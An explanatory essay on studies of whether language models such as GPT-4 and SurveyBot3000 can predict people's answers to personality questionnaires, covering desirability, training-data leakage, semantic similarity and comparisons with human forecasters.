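That would still be knowledge about people, though cruder than the release implies. It is also hard to tell whether people are flattering themselves or describing themselves honestly. Most people may really be more trusting than suspicious, and so would agree more with the flattering item even if they answered candidly. Researchers who measure social desirability have long had this problem, because someone who claims many good qualities may be exaggerating or may actually have them.

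Monsa and colleagues' data would allow a fairly simple test. They could have people who took no part in the study rate every item for desirability, and then check how well these ratings alone predict the item means. If the ratings reached 0.85 on the astrology questionnaire, GPT-4's result would need no further explanation. If they reached only 0.5, GPT-4 must have used something else, such as how common a habit is or how strongly the item words it. (Fewer people will agree that they always lose their temper in traffic than that they sometimes do.)

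### How far it could explain the item correlations

Knowing how flattering each item is also helps a forecaster predict the correlations between items, even though this seems to require a deeper knowledge of personality. People with a high opinion of themselves tend to agree with many flattering items and reject many unflattering ones, whatever the items are about, and people with a low opinion of themselves tend to do the reverse. Two flattering items will therefore correlate positively even if they concern different traits.

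*Correlations between person-descriptive items are predictable* (2020) turned this idea into a formula. The formula subtracts the midpoint of the scale, which is 5 on a scale from 1 to 9, from each item's desirability rating, then multiplies the results for the two items. For example, raters might give "keeps promises" and "is kind to strangers" an 8 each, "lies to get ahead" a 2, and "prefers tea to coffee" a 5. The first two items give 3 × 3 = 9, so the formula predicts that their answers will rise together. "Keeps promises" and "lies to get ahead" give 3 × (−3) = −9, which predicts that one will rise as the other falls. Any pair that includes the tea item gives 0, so the formula predicts no relation.

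The formula ignores which trait an item belongs to, yet its products correlated with the observed item correlations in every sample, at values from 0.36 to 0.80. The average was 0.49 when people rated themselves and 0.71 when they rated others, probably because a rater's overall liking for the person matters more in ratings of others.

GPT-4's 0.74 and 0.69 are for self-ratings, so the right average to compare them with is 0.49. Squaring these figures shows that GPT-4's predictions account for about half of the variation in the observed correlations, and the formula for about a quarter. This suggests that GPT-4's predictions reflected more than which statements sound good. However, the figures for GPT-4 and the formula come from different items. The DSM-5 items are drawn from descriptions of disorders, and some are reverse-worded, so many may be clearly flattering or clearly unflattering.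 The formula could do much better than 0.49 on such a questionnaire.

A partial correlation would show how much of GPT-4's success remains after allowing for desirability. Write P for GPT-4's predicted correlations, O for the observed ones and D for the products from the formula. The partial correlation is then

(r(P,O) − r(D,O) · r(P,D)) / √( (1 − r(D,O)²) · (1 − r(P,D)²) )

For the DSM-5 questionnaire, GPT-4's predictions correlated with the observed values at 0.74, which is r(P,O). If the formula correlated with the observed values at 0.49 and with the predictions at 0.60, the partial correlation would be 0.64, and flattery would explain little of the result. If those two correlations were 0.70 and 0.90, the partial correlation would be only 0.35. The real values are unknown, so both cases are possible.

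Flattery also affects how to interpret the human answers to the DSM-5 questionnaire. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers who tested the formula concluded that a scale may reach good internal consistency solely because its items express the same favourable or unfavourable attitude. People who called themselves avoidant also tended to call themselves dependent, possibly because both descriptions are unflattering and someone in low spirits might accept either.

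### Better predictions for the less coherent questionnaire

GPT-4 predicted the item means better for the astrology questionnaire, at 0.85 against 0.71, even though the traits under each astrological element didn't belong together. Each mean describes a single item, so predicting it doesn't require the traits to belong together.

The correlation could be higher for astrology even if GPT-4's estimates were no closer. If its typical error were 0.3 points on both questionnaires, and the errors were unrelated to the predictions, r would be 0.86 when the predicted means had a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.71 when they had a standard deviation of 0.3. Those values are almost exactly the reported results, so the gap could arise because the astrology items varied more in how readily people agree with them. This is a guess, but a plausible one, since an astrology book describes both the virtues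 and the faults of each sign, while a manual of disorders is mostly about problems.

The number of items also matters, but the press accounts don't give it. A gap between 0.71 and 0.85 could still be chance if each questionnaire had 50 items, but chance would be an unlikely explanation if each had 100.

Accurate predictions of the means don't show that a questionnaire is good. A psychologist who used them to choose between the DSM-5 questionnaire and the astrology one would have chosen the astrology one. TechRadar blurs this point by going straight from the correlations for the means to the DSM-5 questionnaire's "decent internal consistency", as if those correlations implied it. The internal consistency came from how the 600 people's answers correlated with each other, and GPT-4's estimates of the means have no bearing on it.

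In the release carried by Therapy Toronto, Monsa makes a stronger claim that language models "function as an informed evaluator of their own output". The predicted item correlations are more relevant for this purpose, because a psychologist could use them to calculate alpha before anyone answers. If GPT-4 predicted that the items under the fire signs would be unrelated, the psychologist could regroup or discard them without paying for a survey.

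For this to work, the predicted correlations must be right in size as well as in order. Suppose ten items really correlate at 0.1 on average, and a model predicts every correlation 0.2 too high. Its predictions would still correlate perfectly with the observed values, but the psychologist would calculate an alpha of 0.81 from them and keep the scale, although the real alpha is 0.53. An r of 0.74 or 0.69 doesn't rule out this kind of error.

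A direct test would compare alpha calculated from GPT-4's predictions with alpha from the human answers, for every scale in both questionnaires. If the predictions had already shown that the astrological elements were less coherent than the DSM-5's clusters, that would be good evidence for Monsa's claim. None of the press accounts mentions such a comparison. Even a successful test would only be about consistency, because GPT-4 could predict every answer correctly and the questionnaire could still fail to identify anyone with a disorder. The release's statement that researchers can use the method to "directly test their validity for clinical use" therefore goes too far.

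### Whether GPT-4 could have known the answers already

When a model does well on a test, researchers have to check for leakage, which means the answers were in its training data. Monsa told The Jerusalem Post that this couldn't have happened, because the questionnaires weren't on the internet. The timing is an even better safeguard, since GPT-4 made its predictions before the 600 people answered.

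This sets the study apart from some earlier work. In *The use of ChatGPT for personality research* (de Winter, Driessen and Dodou, 2024), GPT-4 answered an established ten-item version of the BFI in the role of invented people. Its average answers correlated strongly with published averages for real people. But GPT-4's training data may have included both the items and the averages, so memorization could explain part of that result.

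New wording doesn't entirely remove the problem, though. Questionnaires about paranoia and trust commonly include items about suspecting other people's motives, and psychologists have published averages and correlation tables for many of these questionnaires. GPT-4's training data could have included dozens of items similar to "often suspects others' motives", and GPT-4 could have based its predictions on their results. That would be a reasonable inference from similar cases, much like one a psychologist would make, but a reader couldn't conclude that GPT-4 had worked out the answers from ordinary language alone.

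The four results are weak evidence that GPT-4 did not rely mainly on published averages. Psychologists have written many questionnaires about personality disorders and far fewer based on the zodiac, so if GPT-4 had relied on those averages, it should have predicted the DSM-5 means better than the astrology means, but it did worse. The evidence is weak because the difference could come from how much the items vary, and because an astrology item about impatience looks much like an ordinary one once the name of the sign is gone.

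Researchers could test the idea properly by finding the published item most similar to each of GPT-4's and checking whether the predictions get worse as the similarity decreases. If accuracy fell sharply for items unlike any published one, GPT-4 would be depending on earlier questionnaires. Roughly constant accuracy would make a much stronger case that GPT-4 has a broader knowledge of personality.

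These items may also have been easy because GPT-4 wrote them, probably as fluent, conventional statements with a plain meaning and tone. Psychologists sometimes write subtler items, or ones that respondents interpret in unexpected ways. Testing whether this matters would have required GPT-4 to predict answers to items by human authors from the same two books.

### "Innate understanding"

According to the release, the predictions show that language models have "an innate understanding of personality dynamics at a population level". Columbia Gorge News, which ran a news agency's version of the story, put the word "innate" in quotation marks. The caution was justified, because innate knowledge is present from the start and GPT-4 had no knowledge before its training.

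Monsa was more careful when The Jerusalem Post asked what "understanding" meant here. She said the model "doesn't understand by itself; it learns from statistical patterns". She added that it wasn't "born" with psychological knowledge, which became natural or innate from what it learned. By "innate" she seems to mean that nobody set out to teach the model psychology.

This is a reasonable claim about OpenAI's intentions, but it is less informative about the training data. Monsa's statement that the model "wasn't trained in it" is doubtful if the data included psychology textbooks and articles, as they very probably did. The four correlations would look the same whether GPT-4 learned which traits go together from novels and online arguments or from tables in journals.

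GPT-4 has some understanding of how groups answer these questionnaires, if understanding means being able to predict new cases. The word could also mean knowing why avoidant people also tend to be dependent, or noticing when a group is unusual. The study offers no evidence of that kind of understanding, because GPT-4 had to give numbers and not reasons.

### Other languages and cultures

In the release, Monsa said she expects the predictions to be weaker for people who speak other languages or live in other cultures. In The Jerusalem Post, she said the results might not be relevant to them at all.

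Predictions of item means and item correlations could be less accurate for different reasons. Item means depend on what people are willing to say about themselves. Where modesty is a virtue, fewer people will strongly agree that they are talented or hard-working, even if they believe it, so a model that has learned American habits of self-description would guess too high. Item correlations depend more on which traits go together, and the Big Five's mixed results outside the West suggest that this varies too.

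Translation may make an item stronger or milder, which changes its average answer even if the two groups of people are alike. If GPT-4 predicted Japanese answers badly, a researcher would have to work out whether its errors were about the people or the wording.

Carpi and De Vincenzo's study of Italian students comes close to testing such estimates outside English. But GPT-4 answered the questionnaire itself in that study instead of estimating a group's average answers, so the study doesn't establish how accurate direct estimates would be in Italian.

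A good result in a second country would also be easy to misread. Suppose researchers gave the same items to people in the United States and Japan, and the item means in the two countries correlated at 0.8. A model that predicted the American means perfectly and gave the same numbers for Japan would score 0.8 there without using any information about Japan. A better test is to have the model predict the difference between the countries on each item, then compare those predictions with the real differences. This model would predict zero for every item and fail. In the tests that Monsa's laboratory is running, this comparison would show whether the models can predict local differences or are applying a Western pattern everywhere.

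### Repeating the study

Other researchers can no longer repeat the predictions with GPT-4 in the usual way. In an email to developers, which a user reproduced on OpenAI's forum as *Deprecation notice*, the company said it would shut down GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo on 23 October 2026, eleven weeks after the paper came out. This applied to the API, which lets researchers send requests from their own programs. According to another forum user's list, OpenAI had already removed the earliest version of GPT-4 in March. Researchers can't use ChatGPT instead. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed even GPT-4o, a later model, from ChatGPT in February 2026.

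By November, GPT-4 was no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, but it doesn't promise this for GPT-4, and few psychology departments could afford it. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are closer to GPT-4 than the current models are, remain available through the API until 14 January 2027.

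Newer models could probably make better predictions, but leakage would again be a problem. iScience is an open-access journal, so companies can easily include the paper in their training data. The training data for a model trained after August 2026 may therefore include the paper, as well as the items and results if they are available online. Researchers who want to use such a model should write new items first. For the original items, a model from before the publication date would be better. Several companies have released models that anyone can download, so a researcher can keep a copy and run the same test years later.

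If Monsa and colleagues kept GPT-4's estimates, anyone with the questionnaire items could repeat the comparison without running the model again. They could give the items to another 600 people and compare the new answers with the old predictions. That would show whether the predictions hold more generally or just happened to fit one group of respondents.

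## SurveyBot3000: predicting correlations from the wording of questions

GPT-4 gave its predictions only as numbers, and nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the model to see how it reached them. In 2025, Hommel and Arslan, two psychologists at Leipzig University, presented SurveyBot3000, a small language model that is easier to follow. It predicts how strongly the answers to two items will correlate. They built it by further training a freely available model on survey data, and released it for anyone to download.

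### From a sentence to 768 numbers

The starting model, which Hommel and Arslan call SBERT, had learned from 160 gigabytes of English text, including Wikipedia, books and news articles. It splits a sentence into words or parts of words and gives each piece a list of numbers. The numbers depend on the surrounding words, so "party" gets a different list in "I am the life of the party" than in "I always vote for the same party". The model combines these lists into one list of 768 numbers for the whole sentence, called the sentence's vector, or embedding.

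A vector can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 768 dimensions. Training adjusts the model until sentences with similar meanings point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows line up. For two vectors a and b, the formula is

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / ( √Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ² )

where i runs from 1 to 768. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and -1 if they point in opposite directions.

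This is nearly the formula for r. Yanitski and Westbury (2026) explain in *semanticfa*, a paper on analysing questionnaires without respondents, that the two formulas become identical if you first subtract each vector's average from every number in it. But an item correlation is calculated from the answers of several hundred people, while cosine similarity is calculated from two lists of numbers that describe wording. Hommel and Arslan hypothesised that the two values would still agree, so that a cosine of 0.4 would predict an item correlation of about 0.4.

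SurveyBot3000 can't predict the mean answer to an item, because two statements can be closely related whether most people agree with both or reject both. It can therefore make only the second of GPT-4's two forecasts, the correlations between items.

### Why opposites look alike

Before its extra training, the model gave "I am the life of the party" a cosine similarity of 0.32 with "I make friends easily" and 0.35 with "I keep in the background", which is close to its opposite. Used as predictions, these numbers would mean that people who call themselves the life of the party agree with the other two statements about equally.

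Opposite statements can have similar vectors because they have a lot in common. Suppose a vector had only three numbers, showing whether a sentence is an everyday statement about oneself, whether it is about social life, and whether it expresses liking or disliking company. (The actual vectors have 768 numbers, which don't have such tidy meanings.) "I am the life of the party" might be (2, 2, 1) and "I keep in the background" (2, 2, −1). Their cosine is (4 + 4 − 1) / (3 × 3), or 0.78, because they differ only in the third number.

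Reversing the sign of the whole vector, as one reverses the answers to a reverse-worded item, doesn't solve this. It turns (2, 2, −1) into (−2, −2, 1), which now has the same sign as the first sentence's vector for company but the opposite sign for everything else. The problem remained in a much larger recent model, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers. Yanitski and Westbury tried the reversal with that model on a 50-item Big Five questionnaire. It didn't improve the match with people's raw answers, and it made the match with reverse-scored answers worse. Without the reversal, opposite items on the same trait had an average similarity of 0.58, and items on different traits had 0.57.

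### Two rounds of training

Hommel and Arslan first taught their model about opposites. They used a public collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs in which people had marked whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. They kept the original model's cosine for each pair but made it negative if the sentences contradicted each other. For example, "the moon is shining" and "it is a sunny day" had a cosine of 0.46, so the new target was −0.46. They then trained the model to produce vectors whose cosines were closer to these targets.

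The second round of training was meant to reduce the influence of words that have little to do with personality. The original model gave "I often feel blue" a similarity of 0.28 with "I feel that my life lacks direction", which also concerns depression, but 0.26 with "I often forget to put things back in their proper place", apparently because that sentence also contains "often". Hommel and Arslan therefore trained the model on real item correlations from 29 public data sources, each with at least 300 respondents, so that it could learn which parts of a sentence matter for how people answer.

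The researchers kept only 90,424 of their 204,424 item pairs. They had divided the data into portions for training, adjusting and testing the model, and they dropped many pairs so that no item appeared in more than one portion. Otherwise, a test pair could have included an item used in training.

In *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, Wulff and Mata (2025) trained a closely related model on 200,000 pairs of personality items. Its predictions correlated with the observed item correlations at 0.96 for items in its training data, but at 0.64 for new items. Its task was also easier than SurveyBot3000's, because Wulff and Mata ignored the sign of each correlation and so avoided the problem of opposites. Their 2023 attempt, which used an OpenAI model with no special training, reached only 0.22.

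### The pilot and the test on new items

For the pilot, Hommel and Arslan used 87,153 item pairs from a separate personality study. For a harder test, they then recruited 470 Americans to answer 246 items from questionnaires on work, emotions, mental health, morality and social attitudes, including one on military uses of AI. After removing people who seemed to have answered carelessly, they had 387 respondents and 30,135 item pairs.

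| What the model predicted | Pilot | New test | New test, before the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item correlations | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Reliabilities (Cronbach's alpha) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Correlations between scales | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Each figure is a correlation between predicted and observed values, as are GPT-4's 0.74 and 0.69. GPT-4's figures are close to the pilot result for item correlations, which also came from personality items. The trained model's figures are adjusted for chance variation in the human answers, but this makes little difference. Without the adjustment, the 0.59 would be 0.57.

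The typical error for item correlations was 0.17. If SurveyBot3000 predicts 0.30, the real value could easily be 0.13 or 0.47, so the two items might be nearly unrelated or clearly belong together. Hommel and Arslan compare the accuracy for scales to that of a small pilot study. A negative prediction is about as precise as a survey of 80 people, and a positive one as a survey of 20.

The researchers submitted their plan for peer review before collecting new data, as the editor, Vuorre (2025), confirms in *Using large language models to predict relationships among survey scales and items*. They also uploaded the predicted item correlations in advance but, because of a misunderstanding between them, did not upload the predictions for reliabilities and scales or freeze the code. Those two results are therefore less protected against later adjustments. The researchers also relaxed their rules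 for excluding careless respondents, because the original rules, based on a misreading of the literature, would have left only 136 people. Accuracy for the item correlations stayed between 0.57 and 0.59 under every set of rules they tried.

### Why accuracy fell

The new items covered a much wider range of subjects than the training data, which was mostly about personality. Accuracy was 0.75 for pairs of items about work but only 0.34 for pairs about social attitudes. The figure for attitudes is low partly because those items correlated only weakly with each other, which left less variation to predict. The model's typical error for them was about average. Hommel and Arslan also note that the subjects differ in sentence length and complexity, so they can't tell how much of the drop is due to the subject itself.

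The model also still confused some opposites, predicting a positive correlation for 67% of pairs when only 59% were positive. Correcting every wrong sign would raise accuracy from 0.57 to 0.68. Wrong signs therefore account for much of the remaining error, but they don't necessarily explain the drop since the pilot, where the model probably made similar mistakes.

### Why scales are easier to predict than items

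SurveyBot3000's typical error was almost the same for scales (0.16) as for items (0.17). In the table, its predictions look much closer to the truth for scales mainly because the real correlations between scales vary more.

Suppose two scales have five items each, and items on the same scale correlate at 0.3. If items from different scales correlate at 0.1, the two scale scores correlate at

5 × 0.1 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) = 0.23

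If items from different scales correlate at 0.2 instead, the scale scores correlate at 0.45. A difference of 0.1 in the item correlations becomes more than 0.2 in the scale correlations, because adding up several answers averages out what is specific to each. The model's errors partly cancel, because some of its predictions are too high and others too low. They would grow in the same way as the difference above if the model were wrong in the same direction about every pair of items. For pairs of scales with at least five items each, accuracy reached 0.88.

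The model also had some human help with the scale predictions, because it didn't have to work out which items were reverse-worded. Hommel and Arslan could identify those items from the scoring instructions, and they reversed the items' vectors before averaging all the vectors in a scale.

The correlation of 0.84 for reliabilities calls for more caution because it covers 200 scales made of randomly chosen items as well as 57 real ones. The researchers added the random scales because nearly all published scales have a fairly high alpha. Much of the 0.84 comes from the difference between real and random scales. For the 57 real scales alone, the correlation was 0.64.

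Monsa's claim that GPT-4 is an "informed evaluator" of its own questionnaires would need this kind of test, which SurveyBot3000 passes only in part. When it predicted an alpha above 0.60, its typical error was below 0.10. Across all the scales, including the random ones, the typical error was 0.27. A psychologist could therefore put some trust in a high prediction but shouldn't discard a scale because of a low one. Yanitski and Westbury describe a similar imbalance in a study of a character-strengths questionnaire with 31,697 respondents. Every factor structure that fitted the similarities in wording also fitted people's answers, but so did about half of the structures that didn't fit the wording.

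### Whether the correlations come from the questions or the people

A computer can predict a good part of how people's answers to a survey correlate without any data from those people. One explanation is that the correlations come partly from the wording of the questions. Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014) made this argument in *Predicting Survey Responses*, using the example that anyone who agrees that today is Monday will also agree that tomorrow is Tuesday. A survey with both statements would find a nearly perfect correlation, but it would reflect only what the words mean. Similarly, someone who agrees with "I like to work here" will probably agree with "I do not want to quit this job".

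Arnulf and colleagues call this the semantic theory of survey response. They tested it on three workplace surveys with almost 2,900 Norwegian respondents, using older methods of comparing texts. Similarity of meaning accounted for 47% to 79% of the variation in the correlations between items. If they are right, a survey result linking inspiring managers to more motivated employees may reflect little more than the similar meanings of "inspiring" and "motivating".

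These percentages make the theory look somewhat better than it is. The text-comparison methods couldn't handle opposites and treated "It is raining" and "It is not raining" as very similar. In the largest survey, the researchers therefore used leadership theory to decide which pairs should have a negative sign, and they were right about 255 of the 264 negative ones. They also fitted their statistical model to the same correlations they then used it to explain. Hommel and Arslan's test on new items was much stricter.

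One exception to the theory was a 60-item Big Five questionnaire. Arnulf and colleagues gave it to 5,332 business students, and similarity of meaning accounted for only 0.4% of the variation in the correlations between items. They had expected a poor result, because people who write personality questionnaires choose items about many different kinds of behaviour instead of rephrasing one statement.

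Part of the failure in 2014 was probably due to crude tools, since newer methods find a much stronger link between the wording of personality items and how the answers correlate. *Rethinking psychometrics through LLMs* (Ravenda, Preti and colleagues, 2025) compared ten language models on a 50-item Big Five questionnaire that about a million people had answered. Within each trait, similarity of wording correlated with the observed item correlations at 0.20 for the weakest model and 0.69 for the best. The items and answers were the same each time, so how strong the link appears depends heavily on the model used to compare the wording. Its strength matters for GPT-4's result because, if the meaning of the items hardly affected the correlations, a model that predicted them would have to know something about people.

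The best of these models may also pick up more than meaning. Hommel and Arslan write that SurveyBot3000 works from "nothing but semantic information". In the peer review that Vuorre published, the psychologist Zak Hussain objected to this phrase because even small language models probably encode other things, such as how socially desirable a statement is. Hussain added that leakage was possible here too. Hommel and Arslan then searched the original model's training text and concluded that leaked items didn't explain their results.

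SurveyBot3000 also can't settle the argument in favour of the semantic theory because its second round of training used real people's answers. The model reached 0.33 on the new items before either round of training, and 0.59 after both. Some of the gain came from learning about opposites, which is a matter of meaning. The rest may come partly from learning facts about people that aren't contained in the meanings of words, such as which habits tend to occur together.

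The semantic theory also makes it harder to interpret comparisons between cultures. Arnulf and colleagues calculated their similarities from English texts, but the predictions worked for Norwegians who had answered in Norwegian. *Culture Blind Leadership Research*, a later paper on the theory, examines whether surveys of this kind can detect cultural differences at all. If Monsa's laboratory finds that a model predicts answers well in another language, one possible reason is that the translation was good.

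### Links that the wording doesn't reveal

The best way to separate the two explanations is to look at statements that seem unrelated but that the same people tend to accept. Ma and Powell (2025) did this in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* They asked 376 American adults how far they agreed with 64 statements on a wide range of public issues. People who wanted the government to prioritise climate change, for instance, also tended to think that more guns are bad for society. The correlation was 0.58, although neither statement implies the other.

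Ma and Powell then told GPT-4o how a person had answered one statement and asked it to predict the same person's answer to another. They did this for every pair of statements and each of the five possible answers, which took 20,160 requests. For each pair, they calculated the correlation between the five answers they supplied and the five that GPT-4o predicted. These correlations correlated at 0.77 with the ones from human answers.

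In the same data, cosine similarity of wording correlated at only 0.33 with the strength of the links between people's attitudes. When Ma and Powell kept only the pairs with a cosine below 0.20, GPT-4o's accuracy fell slightly, from 0.77 to 0.72. If the model had relied mainly on similar wording, it should have done far worse on these pairs.

GPT-4o was much better at ranking the correlations than at estimating their size. The human correlations ranged from −0.65 to 0.76, while many of GPT-4o's were close to −1 or 1, largely because of the method. If GPT-4o predicts 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4 for people who answered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to the first statement, the correlation is already 0.95, because the calculation leaves out the differences between people who gave the same first answer. A psychologist couldn't use such values to calculate alpha.

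Ma and Powell also had GPT-4o predict a respondent's answer to one statement from their answers to three others. It chose the right option out of five 43.5% of the time when the three statements were similar to the target, and 40.4% when they were dissimilar but related in the human data. Guessing would have been right 29.4% of the time, so GPT-4o did better than guessing even without similar wording.

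This is strong evidence that language models do more than match similar sentences, but weaker evidence that GPT-4o can work out unfamiliar links for itself. The statements came from Pew Research Center surveys, and Americans have written a lot about which political opinions go together. A model could have learned the link between climate and guns from that writing without any deeper knowledge of how people form their views.

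In *LLMs as survey respondents*, Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026) report signs of this kind of dependence. They gave three recent language models some of each respondent's answers to a survey and had the models predict the rest. They compared the models with a simple program that chose whichever answer was closest in wording to one the person had already given. All three models beat the program on a survey about self-driving cars, whose data are public. On a survey about light electric vehicles, whose data are not publicly available online, the models did no better than the program when they had only a fifth of the answers. The researchers suggest that the models had memorized nothing relevant to the second survey and relied on similarity of meaning instead, though they tested only two surveys.

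Some correlations between answers may be especially hard to predict from wording. *SEMbeddings*, a paper on checking questionnaires before anyone answers them, notes that language models can't directly detect social, environmental or genetic causes of a correlation. Yanitski and Westbury cite a Japanese study of 145 psychiatric symptoms in which insomnia and physical complaints formed one factor in people's answers but not in the wording. The two may occur together for bodily reasons, even though people describe them in different words.

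Monsa and colleagues' DSM-5 questionnaire could contain both kinds of link. A model could predict a correlation between fear of rejection and fear of abandonment from the wording alone, but predicting one between suspecting others' motives and avoiding company would require some knowledge of people. The researchers could find out how much each kind contributed without recruiting anyone new, by calculating the cosine similarity of every pair of items with an ordinary sentence model and checking how well it predicts the correlations they have already observed. They could then keep only the dissimilar pairs, as Ma and Powell did, and see how far GPT-4's 0.74 falls.

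## Language models against lay people and psychologists

GPT-4's 0.74 for item correlations is hard to judge without knowing how well people do at the same task. Nobody asked people to predict the answers to the DSM-5 and astrology questionnaires. The closest human benchmark comes from Schoenegger and colleagues, who had lay people, academics and AI models from 2024 predict the correlations between items on an older questionnaire.

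### The task

The researchers took 249 pairs of items from the SAPA Personality Inventory, whose developers had collected answers from about 125,000 people around the world. A typical pair is "I am an extraordinary person" and "I am easily discouraged". For each pair, the forecasters predicted the correlation between people's answers to the two items.

The 254 lay people first took a short lesson on correlations and had to pass a quiz, which they could retake. They then used a slider to make predictions for 30 randomly chosen pairs. The 272 academics, who worked in psychology or behavioural science, did the same but could skip the lesson. Of the academics, 44% were graduate students and 36% were professors. Nobody earned more for being accurate, so the results may understate what people can do. Even with a financial incentive, though, judges in Abdurahman (2023) only matched a program at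 predicting how people would rate new personality items.

The language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, received far more elaborate instructions than the people did. The researchers told the models to reason like experts, consider that there might be no correlation, look for arguments against their own estimate and take a deep breath. They also mentioned a tip. According to the journal's published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer asked how the models would have done with the lay people's instructions. The researchers responded by testing a different model setting, which didn't answer the question.

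The fifth forecaster was PersonalityMap, a neural network built for this task. It takes two items, each converted into a vector, and predicts their correlation. Its developers trained it on 992,003 item pairs with known correlations. The training data included no items from the test.

### Individuals and crowds

| Forecaster | Average error of a single forecaster | Correlation between median predictions and the truth |
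|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Academics | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| PersonalityMap | 0.07 | 0.91 |

Schoenegger and colleagues calculated errors separately for each person and each run of a model. For the correlations, they took each group's median prediction for every pair, or the median of three runs for each language model, and compared the 249 medians with the real values. PersonalityMap always gives the same answer for a given pair, so they ran it only once per pair.

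All three AI systems had a smaller average error than most individuals. Claude 3 Opus did better than all the lay people and 95% of the academics. GPT-4o did better than 96% of the lay people but only 70% of the academics, so the abstract's claim that all the models outperform "the vast majority" of both groups overstates GPT-4o's performance against the academics. The academics' average errors ranged from 0.08 to 0.86, and the largest is so high that the person may have misunderstood the task.

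The pooled predictions of lay people and those of academics both correlated more strongly with the truth than either language model's predictions. The academics' lead was statistically clear, while the lay people's was borderline. Without pooling, the correlations were only 0.68 for lay people and 0.70 for academics, lower than either model's.

Pooling guesses helps because people make different mistakes. Suppose two items correlate at 0.30, and five people guess 0.60, 0.50, 0.35, 0.10 and -0.10. Their average error is 0.23, but their median guess of 0.35 is only 0.05 too high. A model that predicts 0.45 is closer than four of the five people but less accurate than their median. In the study, each median came from at least 16 lay people or 18 academics, and usually from about 30.

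Combining three runs of the same model cancels out much less error, especially because the researchers had set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero. At the reviewers' suggestion, they also ran GPT-4o 30 times per pair at a temperature of 1. The correlation between its median predictions and the truth was then no longer significantly lower than PersonalityMap's, but it also wasn't significantly higher than with the original three runs.

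More runs would probably not have helped. The reliability of the pooled predictions was already 0.993, where 1 would mean that another 30 runs would give the same averages. Most of the remaining error must therefore have been common to all the runs. The 30 runs of GPT-4o depend on the same training, whereas 30 people have had different experiences and misread items in different ways.

Models can be much less consistent on other subjects. *Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations* (2026) asked a model 50 times for each of several correlations between clinical variables. The 50 answers for each correlation typically had a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.3. For air pollution and lung capacity, they formed two groups, one positive and one negative. The study got steadier estimates by having the model answer comparison questions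 and calculating the correlations from those answers.

### What lay people know

As a group, the lay people did almost as well as the academics, at 0.88 against 0.90. Most people have beliefs about which traits go together, and psychologists call these beliefs an implicit personality theory. *Beliefs about the relationships between personality and intelligence* gives two possible sources for them. People may have noticed that talkative people tend to be happy, or the words "talkative" and "happy" may overlap in meaning.

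The lay people's result makes it more plausible that GPT-4 learned to predict item correlations from ordinary writing. If people without psychological training can reach 0.88 together, the necessary knowledge isn't confined to journals and textbooks. But the lay people had also learned from a lifetime of dealing with others, and it is unclear how much of that knowledge appears in text.

### When error and correlation disagree

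Pooling didn't help the lay people as much with error as with correlation. Claude 3 Opus's median predictions were still closer to the real values than theirs, even though theirs correlated more strongly with the truth. An invented example with four item pairs shows how this can happen:

| Real correlation | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| -0.4 | -0.8 | -0.3 |
| -0.1 | -0.2 | -0.2 |
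| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **Average error** | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| **r with the real values** | 1.00 | 0.84 |

Forecaster A knows exactly how the pairs compare with each other but thinks every correlation is twice as strong as it is. Forecaster B has a better idea of how strong such correlations usually are but puts the last two pairs in the wrong order.

Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the lay people resembled A and the language models resembled B. The lay people tended to overestimate positive correlations, and taking the median of their predictions can't remove an error that most of them share. The academics probably also made smaller errors because they judged the size of correlations better, since their individual predictions correlated with the truth only slightly more strongly than the lay people's. Training in psychology seems to have taught them more about how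 weak most correlations are than about which items go together.

A forecaster who knows nothing about the items can still have a fairly low average error. Two-thirds of the pairs had real correlations stronger than 0.2 in either direction. If those averaged 0.35 in size and the rest 0.10, someone who answered zero every time would have had an average error of 0.27, slightly lower than the typical lay person's 0.29.

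One reviewer argued for giving the correlations more weight. All the real values came from questionnaires in which people described themselves, and habits such as agreeing with everything can inflate the correlations between their answers. A model that predicts the size of these correlations well may have learned about these habits rather than about personality. The researchers replied that the task was to predict the correlations that a survey would find, including any such distortions.

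For someone designing a questionnaire, the researchers' reply is reasonable, because alpha depends on the correlations that people's answers produce. But mistakes like A's are easier to correct. A psychologist who knew the real correlations for a few pairs could see that A's predictions were twice as large as they should be and remove the error by halving them all. Rescaling B's predictions would not put the pairs in the right order. The correlation is therefore the better measure of what a forecaster knows about particular items, while the error shows how far a psychologist can trust the predictions without correcting them.

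The researchers also ran a cruder test, checking only whether each median prediction fell into the right one of three ranges: below -0.1, between -0.1 and 0.1, or above 0.1. They found no significant difference between the five forecasters. Choosing the best forecaster may therefore add little accuracy for someone who only wants to know whether two items are positively related, negatively related or nearly unrelated, though a model is much faster and cheaper than a panel of psychologists.

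### Why GPT-4's 0.74 can't go in the same table

GPT-4's result of 0.74 on the DSM-5 questionnaire can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's slightly higher result or the much higher result of a crowd of lay people, because the tests were too different. Schoenegger and colleagues chose a third of their item pairs from those with correlations below -0.2, a third from those between -0.2 and 0.2, and a third from those above 0.2. Pairs picked at random from a broad questionnaire would mostly have weak correlations, because most would combine items about different traits.

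This choice makes a high r easier to reach, just as more varied items could explain GPT-4's higher figure for the astrology means. A forecaster with a typical error of 0.15, unrelated to the real correlations, would reach an r of about 0.92 if those correlations had a standard deviation of 0.35, but only 0.71 if it were 0.15. The press accounts of the 2026 study don't give the spread of its item correlations, so nobody can adjust the 0.74 for comparison.

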